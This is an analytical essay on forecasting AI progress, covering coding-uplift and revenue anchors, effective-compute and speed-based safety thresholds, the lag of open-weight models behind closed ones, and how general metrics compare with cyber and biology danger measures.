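In August 2026, the group added two more anchors. One is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The simple version of this method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, since an uplift of one means that AI makes no difference:

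time left = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. The formula gives 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. If today's uplift is only 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, the wait is 44 months. If it is 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, the wait is 13 months.

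Subtracting one from uplift is also a choice of scale. Surveys of Anthropic employees put coding uplift at 1.25 in September 2025 and at 4 about seven months later, although the first survey covered only heavy users of the company's coding tool. Uplift minus one therefore doubled every 2 months, while uplift itself doubled about every 4. Uplift would grow from 2 to 20 in 8 months if the first trend continued, and in 14 months if the second did. Kokotajlo's own doubling time is longer than either, partly because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's trend and partly because colleagues he respects expect slower growth.

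The other new anchor is revenue. The group fits the leading developer's annual revenue as an exponential function of the ECI, and finds that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise. It then guesses how much revenue would go with an Automated Coder. If the ECI rises 15 points a year, the next tenfold increase in revenue would take one year. The group expects growth to slow and assumes that revenue will multiply by 5 to 7 each year, so the tenfold increase would take 14 to 17 months.

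The group says all three anchors predict quite similar dates. The medians differ by much less than the uncertainty within any one anchor, such as the range of 13 to 44 months for uplift. This agreement is some evidence that the horizon requirement was not far off, but the same few people chose the parameters for all three anchors. The anchors also use the same simulation of effective compute, so an error there would shift all three dates together. The group tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, with one stated exception, and admits that it may still have been biased towards its earlier views.

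The group judges that progress has run at 70% to 90% of the speed in the *AI 2027* scenario. It calculates that at 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, about a year earlier than under the simple uplift formula. Kokotajlo notes that at 60%, it would arrive in early 2028. He moved his overall forecast only one month earlier because of this comparison.

Three months later, a single new measurement had a larger effect than the choice of anchor. In an update on 10 November, the AI Futures Project concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would probably happen in 2027. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, moved his median date for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, quotes him as saying that the group was influenced most by METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. The newsletter itself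 puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### Safety policies based on distance

Three AI companies also used effective compute in their first safety policies to decide when to test models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 required tests after every fourfold increase, and at least every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from the same year, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In its Frontier Safety Framework of 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

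| Step in effective compute | At 5× a year | At 15× a year | At a million-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (OpenAI) | 5 months | 3 months | 18 days |
| 4× (Anthropic) | 10 months | 6 months | 5 weeks |
| 6× (Google DeepMind) | 13 months | 8 months | 7 weeks |

Rules like these have the advantage of making tests more frequent when progress speeds up. If tests were instead held every three months, effective compute would grow about 30-fold between them at Greenblatt's fastest rate. He estimates that this growth is equivalent to 1.8 standard deviations, almost the whole gap between systems that people might barely be able to contain and systems that they probably could not.

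Their weakness is that they require a company to know its effective compute. Estimates of the gain from better recipes differ so widely that two honest engineers could disagree about whether a model had crossed a fourfold step. The AI Futures Project now shows the ECI by default instead of effective compute, partly because it increasingly doubts that a single figure for training compute determines capability.

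### A policy threshold based on speed

By July 2026, Anthropic's policy included a threshold for the pace of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to AI research. It must also be plausible that the speedup comes from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

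The old rules tracked distance in the lead-time formula, whereas this one tracks speed. Changing a metric's zero or unit leaves the ratio of two speeds the same, but other order-preserving rescalings can change it. For example, if task horizons double every 131 days, the pace of progress doubles about every four months when measured in hours gained per year, but stays constant when measured in doublings per year.

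METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's version of the ECI and found that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

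The spread in estimates of the speed-up changes the lead time considerably. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on this index before October 2025. At that pace, a danger threshold 28 points away would be 22 months off. It would be 12 months off at 1.9 times that pace, 16 months at 1.4 times, and between 8 and 20 months across the full range of estimates.

The result also depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a one-off jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace, but that its unreleased models rule this out. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier model's system card, to 1.9. This weakens the case for a one-off jump, which Claude Opus 5's score had supported in the summer.

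Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two reasons why METR thinks its figure could be too high: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. A low baseline makes any later pace look faster, which is presumably why Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest earlier rate. METR also says its figure could be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

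For the second condition, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup, but is very uncertain. If the policy counted only AI's share, a pace of 1.9 would drop to about 1.7, below the threshold. But the policy requires only that the whole speedup be plausibly due to AI, and Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

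Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing the causes of the speedup could help other developers go faster. He also promised a report on the company's own analysis.

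Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's filing, which bases the decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic does not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it is uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

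Anthropic's reliance on expected models makes sense for a threshold based on speed, because measuring a new pace takes time. METR's figure covers about a year, during which Anthropic made roughly two years of progress at the old rate. A company that waited for such a measurement would lose about a year of its expected lead time before acting. Acting on expected progress avoids some of that delay, but the decision then depends on a forecast, which assumes that the company's index will keep rising in a particular way.

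## Does the metric change how far other developers trail the frontier?

The lead times so far end when the leading developer's own model becomes dangerous. If the danger is misuse, the interval between a closed model first showing a dangerous ability and an open-weight model having the same ability also matters. People can reach a closed model only through its developer, who can monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who publishes the weights permanently loses these options, because anyone can copy the weights, remove the safeguards and run the model in private. AISI calls the interval "preparation time" for defenders who can already use the best closed models.

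Other developers can trail the frontier in score or in time. The score gap is the difference in score between the best closed model and the best open model on a given date. Estimating lead time requires the date gap, which is the time between the dates on which closed and open models first reached a given score.

Rescaling a metric while preserving the order of scores changes the score gap between developers but not the date gap. If the closed and open frontiers both gain 14 ECI points a year, with the open one 8 points behind, the score gap stays constant and the date gap is 8/14 of a year, or about seven months. If capability is instead measured by the exponential of Ho and colleagues' capability score, one unit of which equals roughly 24 ECI points, the score gap grows by about 80% a year, while the date gap is still seven months. One analyst could therefore correctly report a stable score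 gap and another a rapidly widening one from the same results.

Switching to a different test is not a rescaling, because the new test may rank the models differently. It can change both gaps.

### Four months on the ECI

Epoch AI measured the date gap for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the open-weight model with the highest ECI by that day and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months. Epoch AI had previously found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

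The test for "significantly better" is generous to open models. Epoch redraws the benchmark scores many times, refits the index each time, and counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the refits. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 is behind on the central estimates, but it would count as having caught up if it beat Gemini 3 Pro in just one refit out of twenty.

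When Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. This is closer to the score gap, which averaged 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), or about seven months of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

Even a six-month estimate of the lag may be too short. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers tune them more for public benchmarks. Closed developers also hold back some of their best models. If a danger first appears in an unreleased model, the interval begins earlier than public scores suggest, but the extra time is useful only if the developer tells someone about the danger.

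### Other tests, other lags

AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. In tests where a model has to attack a simulated network from start to finish, GLM-5.2 matched only Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of models from 2025.

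That summary slightly understates DeepSeek's lag. On one of the networks, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not the best closed model for cyber tasks even then, so V4-Pro's lag on that network was more than seven months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few networks.

AISI gave the models equal token limits, but on tasks that both models always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker with a fixed budget could make far more attempts with V4-Pro, the open model, so a comparison at equal cost might show a shorter lag.

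There are several other measurements of the lag. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) looked up when a closed model first reached GLM-5.2's score on the Artificial Analysis index. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox and an advocate of open models, fitted trends to METR's task horizons, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). Barry used Epoch's cybersecurity index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a result for a visual test about assembling IKEA furniture. The last row below is calculated from Epoch's estimates of training compute.

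| Metric | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| ECI, January to May 2026 | Best at each date | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| METR task horizon | Fitted trend | 4.4 months |
| Epoch's cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
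| IKEA assembly | Open models as a group | About 7 months |
| Training compute | Kimi K2.5 | Nearly 3 years |

GLM-5.2 appears three times, with lags from 3.4 to nearly 7 months, so the choice of test alone can double a model's lag. The lag can look much longer when measured by training compute. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than the 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP used for GPT-4, released in March 2023. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored only 1.8 ECI points below GPT-5, which had been released less than six months earlier. A government that judged open-weight developers by their training compute would have badly overestimated how much time it had.

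The lag also depends on which developers are compared. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months on the ECI since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Many people who can download a model also can't run it. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists at least 64 AI chips. In 2025, Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. If a danger requires many people to run a model at home, the relevant lag is probably closer to a year than to four months.

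### Is the lag shrinking?

In *Prediction*, Dborin (June 2026) extended a line through the lags on the Artificial Analysis index and found that it reached zero on 3 December. He didn't trust the result, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On that date, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon Ergo 177 days behind.

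Mozilla's fit has a similar problem. In it, the horizons of open models double every 3.9 months and those of closed models every 5.5 months. At those rates, open models would overtake closed ones in roughly a year, which seems a strong conclusion to draw from two short trends.

Few tests can measure progress over a long period. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark suits models from a particular era, so using one fixed set for all models is a mistake. The Artificial Analysis index, for example, uses tests that are hard for today's models, and yaroslavvb warns that models from 2023 bunch together at the bottom. Where scores are this close, a small error can change the estimated lag by months.

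By November, there were reasons to expect a longer lag. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and stronger defences against distillation, and includes an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months. It also reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 65 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index. In June, the best closed model had led GLM-5.2 by 60 to 51. The score gap had doubled, but this doesn't show that the lag had doubled, because Artificial Analysis had changed the index in between.

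Other comparisons also give only a score gap. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* describes a test by the evaluation company Vals in which a restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81% of its objectives in simulated networks and a DeepSeek model achieved 73%. In the harder of two scenarios, the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model achieved 21. Converting either gap into months would require knowing when a closed model first did as well as the DeepSeek model.

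A model can score far below the frontier yet trail it by only a short time if the frontier is moving fast. CAISI, the American government's centre for AI standards, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. AISI found the same model only four months behind on short tasks. Both findings can be right because closed models improved a great deal in those months.

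### When the score gap closes

Fogelson and colleagues ask what happens to the score gap in the long run if one developer keeps increasing its spending on compute and another doesn't. Both benefit from cheaper hardware and better algorithms, so effective compute grows exponentially for both, but faster for the leader. If they start with the same effective compute C₀, then after t years

score gap = P(C₀ × bᵗ) − P(C₀ × aᵗ)

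Here the leader's annual growth factor is b and the follower's is a, with b > a > 1. P is the metric, treated as a smooth, non-decreasing function of effective compute.

If P has an upper limit, the gap shrinks to zero, because both developers approach the same limit. This applies to any benchmark scored from 0 to 100%. If P has no upper limit, the gap closes only if P grows more slowly than log(log C). (The proof also requires P to grow in a regular way, without speeding up and slowing down relative to log(log C) forever.)

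The double logarithm is the boundary because it stops the gap between two exponentials from growing. With a single logarithm, the gap between growth factors a and b is t × log(b/a), which grows every year. A second logarithm turns the difference into a ratio, and the gap settles at log(log b / log a), which is about 0.52 when a is 5 and b is 15.

Almost no unbounded metric in use grows as slowly as log(log C), which would rise by only 0.69 if compute went from 10^25 to 10^50 FLOP. Task horizons and Bradley-Terry strength grow as powers of compute, so the leader's advantage on them keeps increasing. If the ECI is linear in the logarithm of effective compute, as Ho and colleagues assume for their capability score, the gap in points also keeps growing, even though the gap closes on every benchmark in the index.

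Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with METR's data. They assume that the leader's horizon doubles every seven months and that the follower moves along the same path at 55% of the speed, starting level with it at GPT-4. From the same curves, they calculate both the horizon and the chance of success on tasks of a fixed length. Their published constants give these values:

| Years after GPT-4 | Leader's horizon | Follower's horizon | Leader's success on one-hour tasks | Follower's success on one-hour tasks |
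|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 6.3 hours | 58 minutes | 83% | 49% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% | 69% |
| 10 | 14,300 hours | 67 hours | over 99.9% | 97% |

The gap in success rates peaks at about 34 percentage points and falls to under 3 by year 10. Over the same years, the gap in horizons grows from about 5 hours to more than 14,000. Fogelson and colleagues call the results stylised estimates, not forecasts, and the later horizons are far beyond what METR can measure. But the contrast between the two metrics doesn't depend on the exact figures. Customers would eventually have little reason to pay for the leader's model for one-hour tasks, but it would still be worth paying for on a year-long project.

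### A lag that keeps growing

The date gap grows in both cases. In year 10 of this example, the follower is where the leader was in year 5.5, although their success rates on one-hour tasks are almost equal.

Suppose instead that the leader and the follower start with the same effective compute, which then grows 15-fold a year for the leader and 5-fold a year for the follower. The follower reaches the leader's level of year t after t × log 15 / log 5 years, or about 1.68t. It therefore reaches the leader's year-2 level 1.4 years late and its year-5 level 3.4 years late. These delays are the same on every metric that depends only on effective compute and always rises with it, because two developers get the same score on such a metric only when they have the same effective compute.

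When a lag is growing, its size also depends on the direction of measurement. *How far behind are open models?* distinguishes a backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one. In year 5, the follower is where the leader was two years earlier, but it will need another 3.4 years to reach the leader's present level. The published lags are mostly backward-looking, but someone who has just seen a dangerous ability in a closed model needs the forward-looking gap to estimate when open models will have it. AISI accordingly warns that its estimated lag of 4 to 7 months doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jumps in cyber ability made by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

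Open-weight developers have so far kept up much better than the follower in Fogelson and colleagues' example. That follower would have been 16 months behind three years after GPT-4, while most of the measured lags are between 3 and 7 months. We would expect a steady lag if both groups' effective compute grew at the same rate from different starting points. If a follower has a third of the leader's effective compute and both grow 15-fold a year, the follower stays log 3 / log 15 of a year behind, or about five months. Distillation may have helped open-weight developers keep pace without matching the leaders' spending.

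If chip controls and defences against distillation cut the follower's growth to 5-fold a year, the backward-looking lag would increase by about five months each year. It would rise from five months to ten in the first year, slightly more than the nine months in the November estimate.

Fogelson and colleagues conclude that restricting a rival's compute only delays the threat from abilities that become dangerous once a model passes a fixed level, such as reliably reproducing a software vulnerability. Other harms may have no such level. For example, the number of targets an attacker can hit might keep rising with compute, and success against active defenders depends on how strong their defences are. In those cases, a follower that reached the leader's old level could still be much less dangerous than the leader is by then, or could face defences that had improved in the meantime.

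## Which measure tracks danger best?

Whether a follower at the leader's old level is dangerous depends on what it can do to people who are defending themselves, and none of the five general metrics measures that directly. A general metric can still stand in for danger in an estimate of lead time if it meets five conditions:

- It rises with the danger, so a model that can do more harm gets a higher score.
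- Somebody can justify a threshold on it in advance, before any model gets there.
- It still separates models from one another near the threshold.
- Developers or evaluators can measure it before a model's release.
- It is hard to game in either direction, since a developer may want a high score to attract customers or a low one to escape regulation.

The ratings below are rough judgements from the evidence on each metric so far.

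| Metric | Rises with danger | Threshold can be justified | Separates models near it | Available before release | Hard to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Poor since 2025 | Poor | Good | Good | Fair |
| Effective compute | Fair | Poor | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Task horizon | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair | Poor |
| ECI | Fair | Poor | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Elo rating | Poor | Poor | Fair | Fair | Poor |

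Training compute is the most readily available measure because a developer knows the figure before training starts. But it is a poor guide to capability, since GPT-5 was clearly better than GPT-4.5 and probably used less compute. Effective compute partly corrects for this by including algorithmic gains, though estimates of those gains are disputed. Elo ratings from public votes reward style, and few voters ask for anything dangerous.

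Justifying a threshold is the hardest condition to meet. Only the task horizon rates above "poor", because people can at least argue about what an AI could do with a month of skilled work. But METR's measurements become unreliable above 16 hours, about a tenth of a working month, so they can't yet show whether a model is near a one-month threshold.

ECI points have no everyday meaning, but Epoch AI publishes a curve for each benchmark that converts an ECI value into an expected score. If a biologist could justify a danger threshold of, say, 60% on a test of dangerous skills, a forecaster could look up the matching ECI. The conversion is less reliable when the tested skill is only weakly related to general ability.

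### How well general ability predicts particular abilities

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation among 17 benchmarks is 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

The small drop between those two figures supports the idea of a general ability, but a correlation of 0.68 means that the ranking on one test accounts for a little under half of the variation in the ranking on the other. The figures may also overstate how closely the tests agree on models released months apart, which are the ones forecasters mostly need to compare. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that benchmarks covering a long period show higher correlations, because models released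 years apart differ on almost any task.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested general metrics on the forecaster's actual job, which is to predict what future models will score. They started from either a model's training compute or its release date. From there they predicted the test score directly, or went through one of two measures of general ability. One was the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena. The other was a benchmark factor, the weighted combination of test scores along which models differ most. The two-step methods use a straight line and then an S-curve:

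general ability = c × (compute or date) + d

test score = σ(e × general ability + f)

Compute is expressed as a logarithm, and the constants c, d, e and f are fitted to past models. To back-test the methods, Pimpale and colleagues split 38 models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error for frontier models across six question-and-answer benchmarks, in percentage points.

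| Route to the prediction | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the test score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the benchmark factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best method uses only release dates and a general measure of capability, without data on the inputs to a model. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that release date works because it reflects both better algorithms and growing compute. But such a forecast assumes the past pace will continue, so it can't account for a chip shortage or a pause in training.

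Predicting test scores from a model's actual value on each measure removes the error in forecasting that value. Predictions made this way were off by 6.8 points using the benchmark factor, 8.0 using Elo, 10.2 using compute and 14.6 using release date. This comparison covers all the models, not only those at the frontier. It is fairly good evidence that a broad measure of ability predicts particular test scores better than compute does.

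Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the back-test. It included few frontier models, some of the test periods lasted only two months, and almost all the models predated reasoning models. The six benchmarks also consist of questions, while the forecasts that followed were about agents, which work through long tasks with tools.

The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench used a model's release date to predict its Elo rating, then used that rating to predict its test score, because Elo ratings exist for nearly every public frontier model. Separate forecasts covered models running in simple agent software built for the study and models running in the best published agent software. SWE-bench Verified tests software repair, and Cybench tests hacking. RE-Bench tests machine learning research engineering, and a score of 1 on it matches human experts.

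| Test | January 2026, simple software | January 2026, best software | Date of 90%, or expert level on RE-Bench | 95% interval for that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | March 2026 (best software) | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | December 2026 (best software) | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | December 2026 (simple software) | August 2025 to May 2033 |

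The forecasts for January and March 2026 have come due, and the two for December are coming due now. Public leaderboards can be used to check only the forecasts that assume the best software. Checking the others requires running the newer models in the same simple software as before.

The software used to run the model affected the forecast more than the choice of metric did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple software and 62% with the best. The forecast date for reaching 90% was January 2028 with the simple software and March 2026 with the best, a difference of 22 months. The simple-software curve rises by about 2 points a month near its middle, so the typical back-test error of 9.5 points corresponds to only four or five months. A forecaster who uses a general metric to estimate a model's score on a hazard test should consider how an attacker would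 run the model at least as carefully as which metric to use.

### Do tests of dangerous knowledge follow the same line?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured the link between general ability and hazardous knowledge. They built a general score for 26 chat models from twelve ordinary benchmarks, then compared it with the models' results on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers. The rank correlation with general ability was 0.88 for biology, 0.86 for cybersecurity and 0.81 for chemistry. With training compute it was 0.91, 0.86 and 0.83. (Ren and colleagues print these figures with a minus sign, because they count hazardous knowledge as a loss of safety.)

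For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.82 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams meant to measure the same thing. On this evidence, a separate test of hazardous knowledge would have added little to a general index in 2024.

The evidence is old, though, and the models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to others more than a hundred times larger. Almost any measure of ability would rank such a group correctly. Developers can also deliberately weaken the link between general ability and hazard scores. WMDP can be used to check whether a developer has made a model forget dangerous material or refuse to give it, and such a model could have high general ability but a low hazard score.

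Knowledge is also an early step towards harm, and a model can acquire it long before becoming dangerous. The Virology Capabilities Test measures the ability to fix problems in laboratory work with viruses. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists it among the three public biology tests that AI companies use most. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. On questions matched to each expert's field, o3 beat 94% of the experts. The model, released in 2025, would already have crossed a danger threshold set at "better than an expert at virology questions".

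### Cyber ability left the general trend

AISI calculates task horizons for cyber tasks much as METR does for software, but reports them at an 80% success rate. In November 2025, it estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every 8 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that by February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. For a danger threshold three doublings away, the revision cuts the lead time from 24 months to 14. The new estimate changes little when any single model is left out, ranging from 4.1 to 5.0 months.

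Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, while Epoch's public index, the ECI, stayed on its trend line. A forecaster who followed only the ECI would have had no reason to shorten their estimate of the lead time for cyberattacks.

The contrast is a little less sharp than it looks, because the public index has no score for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's internal version did jump when that model appeared. GPT-5.5 is the better example, because it also beat both cyber trends and the public index shows no jump that spring. Software also showed the faster pace. AISI calculates that METR's 80% horizon for software had been doubling every 4.2 months, so a forecaster who watched software tasks would have been much closer than one who watched the ECI.

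AISI also has few cyber tasks left that are hard enough to test the new models. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, even with the cap of 2.5 million tokens. AISI can therefore tell that both models beat the trend, but not by how much. A test aimed at one danger can fail to separate models near the threshold, as METR's general suite does.

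AISI's simulated networks, called cyber ranges, are harder. A full attack on one range, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps through a corporate network. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that Mythos Preview was the first AI to complete it. A later version of the model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and completed AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10.

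A later version of Mythos Preview completed two ranges, up from one for an earlier version, although Anthropic had announced no new model. This is a problem for the fourth condition, availability before release, because an evaluator who tests an early version may publish an estimate of the distance to danger that is already too long.

Even a perfect result on these ranges would not meet the danger threshold, because the networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them. AISI is building versions with active defences, which should better show how an attack on a real company would go.

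Disclosures of software vulnerabilities are a more direct sign than test results. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a spike in disclosures after Claude Mythos, which Epoch AI interprets as a sign that AI is finding vulnerabilities at scale. Disclosures are hard to game and have obvious practical meaning, but they come after people have begun to use the model. They are also an ambiguous measure of danger, because people usually disclose a flaw so that somebody will fix it.

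### Biology: one generation of models, four answers

If the fear is that AI will help amateurs make a virus, the most direct measure is to give amateurs a laboratory and see whether AI helps them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, which ran between June and August 2025 and randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group had only the internet, and the other also had the leading language models of the time, without the safety filters that block dangerous requests.

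The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together model the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They got safety training but no instructions for the experiments. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three tasks in the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

With so few successes, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a second, unplanned analysis. They estimated that AI raises success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4-fold, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

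The effect was much bigger on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models, which included o3 and Claude Opus 4, were about as old as those in the laboratory trial.

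| What the measure counts | Result with mid-2025 models |
|---|---|
| Right answers to virology questions, AI alone | 43.8%, against 22.1% for experts |
| Accuracy on computer-based tasks, novices with AI | 4.16 times that of novices without it |
| Success on a typical laboratory task, novices with AI | About 1.4 times that of novices without it |
| Completion of the core laboratory sequence | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |

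All four rows concern the same danger, but their results range from a threshold already crossed to no detectable effect. The result therefore depends on which measure is used, even when every measure is specific to that danger. The lower rows deserve more weight because they are closer to what an attacker would have to do, but they are also the least precise.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) found that it is only partly right to read the table as showing that AI supplies knowledge and hands-on skill remains the barrier. The researchers, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They focused on a step in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA, a purely analytical task.

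The original study counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 went into their last attempt with both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 people succeeded. Counting only those 29 raises the success rate at the bench from 21% (12 of 56) to as high as 41% (12 of 29). People who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory, so 41% probably overstates how well the rest would have done.

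According to the reanalysis, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly worded questions. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that future trials could find a larger effect, but a reanalysis of old transcripts can't show how large. AISI already reports stronger results from its own work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. That figure is close to Zhang and colleagues' 4.16, and writing a plan is more like the computer-based tasks than the laboratory ones.

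Trials like this are hard to game but slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, and the reanalysis came out in November. At 14 ECI points a year, the frontier gained about 17 points between the end of the trial and the reanalysis, so the most realistic measurement of the danger covers models more than a year behind the ones people are worried about.

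### How much does AI speed up AI research?

For forecasters who fear a runaway acceleration of AI research, the direct measure is how much faster AI makes that research. Anthropic's staff estimate that AI makes them four times as fast at coding, while METR's latest, heavily caveated estimate for software engineers is about 1.2 times. These figures cover different people doing different work, but they lead to very different forecasts.

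Part of the gap arises because coding faster isn't the same as making faster progress. In April, Anthropic estimated that its overall progress would double only if its staff became roughly 40 times as productive. If one assumes a simple power law, that implies

speed of progress = productivity^0.19

because 40^0.19 is about 2. A fourfold productivity gain then makes progress about 1.3 times as fast.

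That is hard to reconcile with METR's October assessment, which implied a speedup of about 1.7 from AI alone. Under the power law, a speedup that large would require a 17-fold gain in productivity. At the bottom of METR's interval, AI's part of the speedup would be about 1.4, which would still require a sixfold gain.

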